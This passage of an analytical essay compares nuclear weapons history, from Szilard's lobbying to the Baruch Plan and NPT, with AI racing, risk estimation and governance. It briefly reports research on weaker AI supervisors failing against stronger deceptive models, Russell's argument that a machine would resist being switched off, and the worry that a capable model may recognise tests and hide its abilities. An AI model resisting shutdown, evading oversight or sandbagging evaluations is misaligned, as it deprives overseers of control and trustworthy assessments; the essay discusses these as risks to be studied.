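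Szilard later recalled that at the committee's first meeting, an army colonel said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist who had helped with the letter, replied that if so, perhaps someone should review the army's budget. The colonel let them have $2,000 for graphite. The sum grew to $6,000, which arrived the following spring, and Szilard could recall no American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium in the meantime. By February 1940 he was desperate, and he and Einstein let the White House know that he would publish his design for a graphite reactor unless the government acted.

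The American programme grew because of work done in Britain. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. An earlier published estimate had been in tons. Their memorandum led the British to set up the MAUD committee, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs received a copy of its report and filed it without showing his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence what the British had found, and the two of them pressed the case in Washington. Ord dates the start of major commitment to September 1942. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before that and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

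Grace therefore found that the letter alerted Roosevelt, but that the committee it prompted does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein goes further. He doubts that the timing of the bomb would have changed if Szilard and Einstein had never written, because some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He admits that this is speculative, and that the committee may have kept scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. He gives most credit for starting the Manhattan Project to Vannevar Bush, the official who took fission research out of Briggs's hands. Ord lists Bush among the people who held the programme back. Bush may have done both, since in Wellerstein's account Oliphant's visit won him over.

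The famous letter probably changed little, but the wider lobbying by physicists who also feared a German bomb had a large effect. Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence all lobbied for a bomb. The memorandum that started the British programme used the argument that had moved Szilard, that Germany might get there first, and said the best answer was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

### The petition of 1945

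By the spring of 1945 Szilard was trying to restrain the programme he had worked to start. In May he urged Oppenheimer, who sat on the panel of scientists advising on the bomb, to oppose using it on Japanese cities, but Oppenheimer disagreed. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. Szilard's original draft, according to the Nuclear Museum, had asked the government to avoid using the bomb at all costs. In the final version, the signatories argued that atomic attacks could not be justified at least until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender, and they asked Truman to weigh the danger of an arms race.

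Szilard's petition probably never reached President Truman. Ord reports that it got no further than James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who opposed it. According to Ord, its main legacy was that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, summarises a report on these failures by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. They conclude that expertise, prestige and access to powerful people are not enough, and that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence must understand the institutions they are dealing with. A commenter on the summary adds that luck played a part, because Roosevelt died just after Szilard had arranged to get a memorandum to him. The commenter also cites the Asilomar meeting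 on recombinant DNA and the treaty that protects the ozone layer as cases where scientists did obtain restraint. In those cases, governments already leaned towards what the scientists advised. Szilard's record fits the same pattern. Editors adopted secrecy while France was falling, and Washington built a bomb during a war, but in 1945 he was asking the same government to hold back a weapon it had just paid for.

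### Racing a rival that had stopped

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in 2022 that the main effect of the physicists' action was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Physicists who dreaded nuclear weapons pressed for a crash programme because they believed they were racing Hitler, and the United States would not have run one without the scientists' advocacy and labour. But Germany decided against its own crash programme in June 1942. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. Belfield suggests that the chances of controlling the bomb might have been much better if it had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

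The dates support part of this. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, eight months before the German decision, so the Americans did not start out racing a rival that had given up. But almost all the money was spent after that decision. Nobody in Washington knew of it, and Ord finds it puzzling how little the Allies spied on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of 1944. The news made hardly any difference when it came out. Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to do so.

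Belfield's claim that Germany had no serious programme at any point in the war is harder to defend. Ord notes that the German programme had more political backing than the American one at an early stage, and that three months before the Americans, it had a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it used up. Germany also had the industrial capacity to build a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Ord considers racing the Germans a reasonable way to stop Hitler having the only bomb, though signs of American work spurred them on slightly. Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

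The decade is a guess. Wellerstein's point that other officials would have taken up uranium, though perhaps on a modest scale, counts against a long delay. In Belfield's favour, the Soviet Union learned from its spies that a bomb was feasible and how to build one, and they would have had less to steal if the Americans had waited. It is also unclear whether delay would have been safer. Teller argued in July 1945 that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so help keep the peace. Most of his colleagues expected the opposite, and Ord does not think anyone can say which effect was stronger.

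Belfield's second case is the "missile gap". In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets might have several hundred within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. Khrushchev had been bluffing, and in 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years.

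This is the clearer of his two examples, because better intelligence could correct the mistaken number and the army and navy had doubted the gap at the time. But two examples do not show that fears of a race are usually mistaken. Belfield also mentions that American officials erred in the other direction when they expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four.

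Both cases do show that people can see a danger without knowing which action will reduce it. Szilard was right in 1933 that a chain reaction was possible and right in 1939 that uranium might sustain one. But he could not tell from either insight whether to suppress the research, speed it up or try to stop the government using the result, and over twelve years he tried all three. The best choice depended on what Germany was doing, which he could not learn from physics. In a race, early action can make catastrophe more likely, so that *q* is larger than *p* in the inequality given earlier. The expected benefit of acting is then negative, and the case against acting is stronger the worse the catastrophe would be.

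### A Manhattan Project for AI

Belfield wrote because he feared that people worried about AI would make the same mistake and support an American sprint to keep ahead of a Chinese one that might not exist. He put the cost of a comparable effort at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $84 billion a year. The percentage holds for the peak year only. Ord's accounts give a total of $1.83 billion, of which 51 per cent fell in 1944. That is about $930 million in an economy of some $220 billion. (Ord also says in passing that peak spending was a two-thousandth of GDP, but that would be only $110 million and does not fit his own accounts.)

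Others cite the same project as a reason to go faster. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain. It wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would give AI equipment national priority in procurement.

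This is a fair lesson in how to build something quickly. Groves obtained the highest wartime priority for the bomb in 1942, and his teams finished two very different designs in time to drop them three days apart. But the commission's conclusion also requires that China is running the same race and that winning it would make the United States safer. On the first point, The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objected on the day of publication that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". The second point was plausible for the bomb, because a country with its own bomb could deter another from using one. It is less plausible for the danger that Russell and Bostrom describe, because a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control would be dangerous whichever country built it.

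A lead may also be too short to be useful. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw its contents and perhaps slightly before. From such cases, Ord estimates that key ideas would leak within two months to two years from an AI project with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. He concludes that developers cannot plan to get ahead first and then use the lead to work on safety, so they have to do safety research alongside their other work. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual help from idealistic communists abroad, which a future rival might lack.

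The government has since adopted the comparison more readily than the recommendation. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched a "Genesis Mission", which it called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform of computers, scientific data and AI models for research in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors. It does not mention AGI, and its funding depends on Congress. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came amid massive cuts to research grants. In October 2026 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members. *Trump names four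 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. That makes it closer to Roosevelt's uranium committee than to the organisation Groves ran.

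## Ruling out disaster before the first nuclear tests

In 1942, Szilard's colleagues twice used physics to check whether their own experiments might end in disaster. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Enrico Fermi calculated how far he could push the first reactor before it ran out of control. Some advocates of restraint now argue that AI developers fail to meet the standard set by these checks.

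### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, Teller and others were studying a bomb in which a fission explosion would set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea fuse too, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Ord points out that a single test, including a secret German one, could then have killed everyone on Earth. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk.

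Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the fire could not spread. LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, sets out the reasoning, though the wartime version may have differed.

Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires enormous heat. Fusion in air can sustain itself only if it adds energy faster than the air loses energy as radiation, so the physicists compared these two rates at a given temperature. Air that hot loses energy quickly because it is full of loose electrons, which radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen.

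Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger, assuming, for instance, that every sufficiently violent collision led to fusion. Even then, *R* exceeded *G* at every temperature. The ratio of *R* to *G*, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. That margin was thin, but a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and no bomb then under consideration could come close. They still concluded that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

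Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes that sentence and writes that the project went ahead with the first test, Trinity, in spite of it. In fact, Trinity took place thirteen months before the report. This may strengthen his point, since the evidence before Trinity was, if anything, thinner. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

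Compton's supposed limit on acceptable risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to the passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculations put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he and Oppenheimer saw no option but to continue while they tried to quantify the risk, because the Germans might be building a bomb. This is hard to reconcile with Compton's remark about the Nazis.

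Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. LA-602 partly supports him, since it contains a ratio of energies and no probability. Compton may have meant the figure to express how sure he wanted to be, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

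### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe was right about the atmosphere. But someone deciding in 1945 whether to allow the test would also have had to consider whether the physicists had made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

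A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

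A one-in-a-thousand chance that a risk estimate is flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They concede that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) contains an extreme example of such an estimate, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the chance of an error matters far more than the figure.

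The same sum for the atmosphere might run as follows. If the argument was sound, ignition was impossible, so the first term is zero. Put the chance of a major error at 1 per cent, and suppose, purely for illustration, that an error would have left one chance in a thousand of ignition:

P(*X*) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

That is ten in a million, more than three times Compton's reported limit, even though the physicists themselves put the risk at zero. The result depends heavily on the invented figure. If the chance of disaster given an error were only one in ten thousand, the total would fall to one in a million, which is within Compton's limit.

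Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a major error, both fail only once in ten thousand times, and the total risk in the example drops to one in ten million. Wartime secrecy made independent arguments hard to get. No outsider reviewed the calculations, and the people doing them wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that the project could have had a separate team analyse the problem from scratch and a "red team" make the strongest possible case against going ahead.

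The Castle Bravo test is an example of a serious error by very good physicists. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that its designers expected to yield 5 megatons. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute energy, so they removed much of the lithium-7 beforehand. The remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The bomb's yield was three times the prediction and more than a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the explosion spread radiation over a much larger area than planned.

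Ord notes that the Los Alamos scientists had spent much longer on the yield of Castle Bravo than on Teller's problem, and knew more about fusion by then. He doubts that they had brought the chance of a major error in 1942 below 1 per cent. One mistake cannot establish an error rate. The Castle Bravo yield was also a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction, whereas LA-602 erred towards overstating the danger at each step. But overestimating the reactions considered does not protect against one that was left out, as happened with lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had acknowledged a gap of this sort when they mentioned the "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way.

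### Chicago Pile-1

Unlike Teller, Fermi could approach the danger gradually. Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, was a stack of 45,000 graphite blocks with about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, built under the stands of a university sports ground. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the number of new fissions per fission. Adding to the pile raised *k*, and pushing in rods covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium lowered it.

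Without delayed neutrons, the reaction would have grown too fast to control once *k* passed 1. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out at the moment of fission. About 0.65 per cent are delayed and come out when fragments of the split nuclei decay, some as much as a minute later. On 2 December 1942 Fermi raised *k* to about 1.0006. Prompt neutrons alone gave a factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or 0.994, which is below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. It doubled every two minutes. If all the neutrons had been prompt, with a thousandth of a second between generations, it would have doubled in little more than a second.

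Above a *k* of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth. At 1.02 the reaction would double roughly every twentieth of a second, much faster than a person can push in a rod. Fermi knew this and stayed well below the limit. He announced in advance which movement of the rod would make the reaction climb without levelling off. He let it double fourteen times, to about 16,000 times its starting level, and shut it down after 28 minutes.

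Yudkowsky and Soares recount the experiment in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress how few conventional safeguards it had. The pile stood in the middle of a city without a containment building, and Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. In their view, the experiment ended well because Fermi's team understood the process, and inspectors and rulebooks would have been little use without that understanding. They argue that AI developers are very far from understanding their systems even a fraction as well.

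Their account overstates how much a runaway reactor resembles a bomb. They write that a reactor explodes if *k* rises a further 0.65 per cent. Such a surge could wreck a pile and contaminate a city, but as Ord explains, a reaction that runs on slow neutrons heats the uranium and drives it apart before much of it can split. The contrast with AI doesn't depend on this. Fermi could calculate the threshold from theory and check it on smaller piles, whereas no AI developer can calculate the point at which a system would escape control. But physicists also knew that a threshold existed, because they had measured the neutrons that fission releases, while researchers still disagree about whether AI has a comparable threshold. The comparison shows that AI developers lack Fermi's grounds for confidence, but not that they are close to a disaster.

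### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, called on companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark and three of his students had named this probability the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). He hoped a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

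The paper examines one strategy for keeping control, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Tegmark and his students treated supervision as a contest and rated the contestants on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They had language models play four games and estimated how often the supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability. The estimate was 9.4 per cent in a war game, 10.0 per cent when the supervisor had to spot a hidden flaw in computer code, and 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game with a secret traitor. It was 51.7 per cent in a debate game, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

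Their mathematics also shows why a risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable when repeated. If control is tested at every interval τ and fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of still having it after time *t* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). With one test a year and a *p* of 10 per cent, that chance drops below half within seven years. With a *p* of three in a million, the same drop would take about 230,000 years. Häggström applies similar reasoning to the 2 per cent risk of extinction that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept from continued AI development. If companies accepted that much risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

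The main objection to a Compton constant is that it would be falsely precise. Teller and Fermi could do their calculation because nuclear physics gave them measurable quantities and laws that held for both small and large systems. Elo ratings measure how existing models perform against one another, and there is no theory to predict whether the pattern continues for a system far beyond human ability. The Guardian reports that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That figure is similar to the failure rates in three of the four games, but he and his students describe those games as simplified and leave a realistic estimate of *p* to future work.

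Sources disagree about Compton's figure, which is a reason for caution about such estimates. Buck wrote three in a million, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives three in 100,000 while calling the story apocryphal, and the Guardian gives one in three million. The highest is ninety times the lowest. Fermi's instruments would have shown within minutes if he had been wrong about *k* by even 1 per cent, but no instrument can correct a mistaken probability of losing control of AI. The flawed-argument formula is little help either, because it mainly corrects estimates close to zero, and an estimate of 10 or 90 per cent may be too high or too low.

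Trying to calculate could still be worthwhile. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to write, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and recommends estimating the chance that each promising control strategy will succeed. Such work forces people to state assumptions that others can then challenge. LA-602 was useful for the same reason, even without a probability.

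### When nobody can do the calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with an imaginary argument about a pile of uranium whose workings nobody understands. One speaker says he would stop adding bricks if scientists could agree on where the danger begins. The other replies that people should worry more when leading scientists warn of a lethal explosion but cannot say when it would start. Häggström likewise thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He points out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research.

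In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues for the general principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He denies that the lack of firm probabilities makes AI special, since decisions about risk often rest on rough and disputed judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. The difference mattered even though neither figure came from large trials.

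Ignorance alone cannot be enough reason to stop, however. In 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman warned that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea, while admitting that he knew little nuclear physics. His inability to rule this out was no reason to cancel the test, because others could rule it out. But no one can rule out some harms, including ones that somebody has made up, so the principle that disaster must be ruled out first seems to forbid almost anything. Price answers that this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, does not arise for AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Those are the same contested estimates criticized for false precision, though, so a critic who distrusts them will not accept this answer.

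The argument for restraint is sounder if it includes a mechanism for the disaster. Teller described how known reactions might cause one, which made it reasonable to demand a calculation before any test. Russell's argument that a machine will resist being switched off also describes a mechanism, and anyone who finds it credible has good reason to put the burden of proof on developers. It is still unclear how long they should wait, because nobody can calculate the benefits of waiting either, or be sure that a pause by careful developers would not leave AI development to careless ones.

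Fermi's method suggests a compromise in which developers enlarge their systems in steps small enough for a mistake to be survivable, and predict the result of each step before taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that even Fermi's last step was a gamble, but it put Chicago at risk and not the human species. The compromise works only if tests on a smaller system show how a larger one will behave. Fermi could trust his small piles because uranium releases the same number of neutrons whether or not it is being measured. Häggström doubts that tests on smaller AI systems show how larger ones will behave, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do.

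## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI policy

Fermi and Teller checked the safety of their own experiments, but after 1945 governments tried to control nuclear technology as a whole. Many people now want governments to do the same with AI. Analysts have compared AI to dozens of other things, but the nuclear comparison now dominates American policy debate, as Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The argument is often simply that AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so governments should control it in the same way, and before a disaster. This premise concerns only the size of the possible loss, *L* in the inequality given earlier. The conclusion also requires that nuclear-style controls would make an AI catastrophe less likely, and the effectiveness of such controls depends on features of uranium and the Cold War that AI may not share.

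### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first proposal for nuclear control was also the most ambitious. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces it to a report that Oppenheimer and other consultants prepared for the US government early in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under his plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security, license the rest, and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system was working.

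Baruch wanted the Authority to own dangerous plants as well as inspect them, because if no one else could run such plants, the existence of another one would prove a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what each plant was for. He also worried about how quickly a country could cheat, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, while building one from nothing might take several years.

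The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own plan, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In December ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan never took effect. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, the diplomat who presented the Soviet plan, was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because mistrust and conflicting interests would probably have defeated the plan even with better terms.

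Later institutions asked for much less. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it began work in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects power stations and research reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without the bomb promise not to acquire it and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to civil technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this bargain became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further.

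Nuclear arms control has worked well enough to explain why people want to copy it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis rejected the nuclear model in a 2023 article for Chatham House, a London policy institute, but they still describe the IAEA's inspections as extraordinarily successful, apart from its failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. The IAEA has also caught several countries breaking the rules and helped to change the behaviour of all of them except North Korea. But the institutions that worked only slowed the spread of a weapon that a few countries already had, and the plan to prevent an arms race failed.

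### Chips in place of uranium

An IAEA for AI would need something to inspect, and most proposals focus on computer chips. Training an advanced model takes data, algorithms and a very large number of specialised chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept this part of it. An advanced model requires chips just as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

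*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", on the grounds that the amount of computing largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium, and pairs an AI agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. It gives the example of a nuclear-powered 960-megawatt data-centre campus, where outsiders can detect and monitor both the data centre and the power station. Governments would not have to commit to an agreement yet, because the United States and its allies are likely to tighten their export controls on chips anyway, which would preserve the option of using chips to enforce an agreement later. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal named after Eisenhower's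 "Atoms for Peace" speech, would have member countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

Supporters of the comparison acknowledge its limits. According to Hatz's summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. It also notes that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights has the finished product and can send copies around the world in an afternoon.

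Chip controls also become less effective as methods improve. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. His figure is for running models, but if the number of chips needed to train one fell at the same rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. Inspectors would then have to find a room instead of a campus. To keep control, governments would have to keep lowering the permitted number of chips, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary businesses. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast.

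In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that export controls on chips only delay competitors, and that what matters is how the time is used. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. This is a sound objection to any plan that relies on chips for permanent control. It matters less to someone who wants a few years for safety research, as long as researchers use the time.

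### The differences between AI and the bomb

Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear fission is a weapon. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so a treaty can allow power stations and forbid those two activities. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

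The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, writing for RWTH Aachen, thinks this contrast is too neat. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where the line was, and governments had to negotiate it because the technology did not determine it. Baruch himself warned that the line between dangerous and safe activities was "not hard and fast" and would need constant revision. Röhrlich is right about the history, but negotiators at least had quantities to argue about, such as the percentage of uranium-235 in a sample. Once they had agreed on a limit, a laboratory could test whether a country had exceeded it. The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which measures what went into a system and only roughly indicates what the system can do.

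Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023, and two that governments built. Companies' lead would make it hard to keep AI as secret as the bomb, but governments can still regulate it, as they do when they license private companies to run nuclear power stations. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

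Copying is a more serious problem. Once a developer publishes a model, no government can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. Klyman and Piliero add that many models only one generation behind the best are free to download. Chip controls can still limit how many copies someone runs and delay the next model, but they can do almost nothing else about a model that is already public.

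Compliance would also be harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons that their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz still take nuclear arms control as their model for military AI, and want AI researchers to invent the missing tests.

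In a 2023 study that Hatz also reviews, Baker argues more hopefully that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if treaties concentrate on chips and researchers develop the methods in advance. But inspectors would face a harder version of the problem that worried Baruch. A country that seized a nuclear plant would still have needed months to make a bomb, whereas one that left an AI agreement could start a forbidden training run almost at once, on the same chips that had been serving ordinary customers.

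Afina and Lewis object on different grounds. They argue in a Chatham House article that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, while no hard scientific evidence exists for such a risk from AI. They fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that moving too fast to control AI could itself do damage. Their contrast holds after Hiroshima, when serious negotiations began, but not before. In early 1939 Fermi could give only a rough guess that a chain reaction was possible. Röhrlich notes that even for the period after 1945, it is too simple to say that shocked leaders resolved to stop the bomb spreading, since several of the people involved thought its spread inevitable. Still, Afina and Lewis are right that governments negotiated over a danger that nobody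 disputed, and AI negotiators could not count on that.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both the methods of the nuclear model and its aim of nonproliferation, or keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues instead for resilience, which means accepting that the capability will spread and making society better able to withstand and recover from misuse. They think governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long as AI becomes cheaper to develop. They also think the attempt would concentrate AI in a few organisations, so that one theft or failure could do enormous damage, and would deprive defenders of useful tools.

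Email fraud is one of their examples. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender wants to advertise a product or steal a password, so a developer cannot build a model that helps only with advertising. Email filters and web browsers can block the fraud later, whoever wrote the message. Similarly, software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do.

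Klyman and Piliero also want governments to limit conduct where they cannot limit technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither country could stop the other acquiring the means to do so. A Cold War agreement on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships without limiting the ships themselves, and required each side to give notice of such manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice of large training runs.

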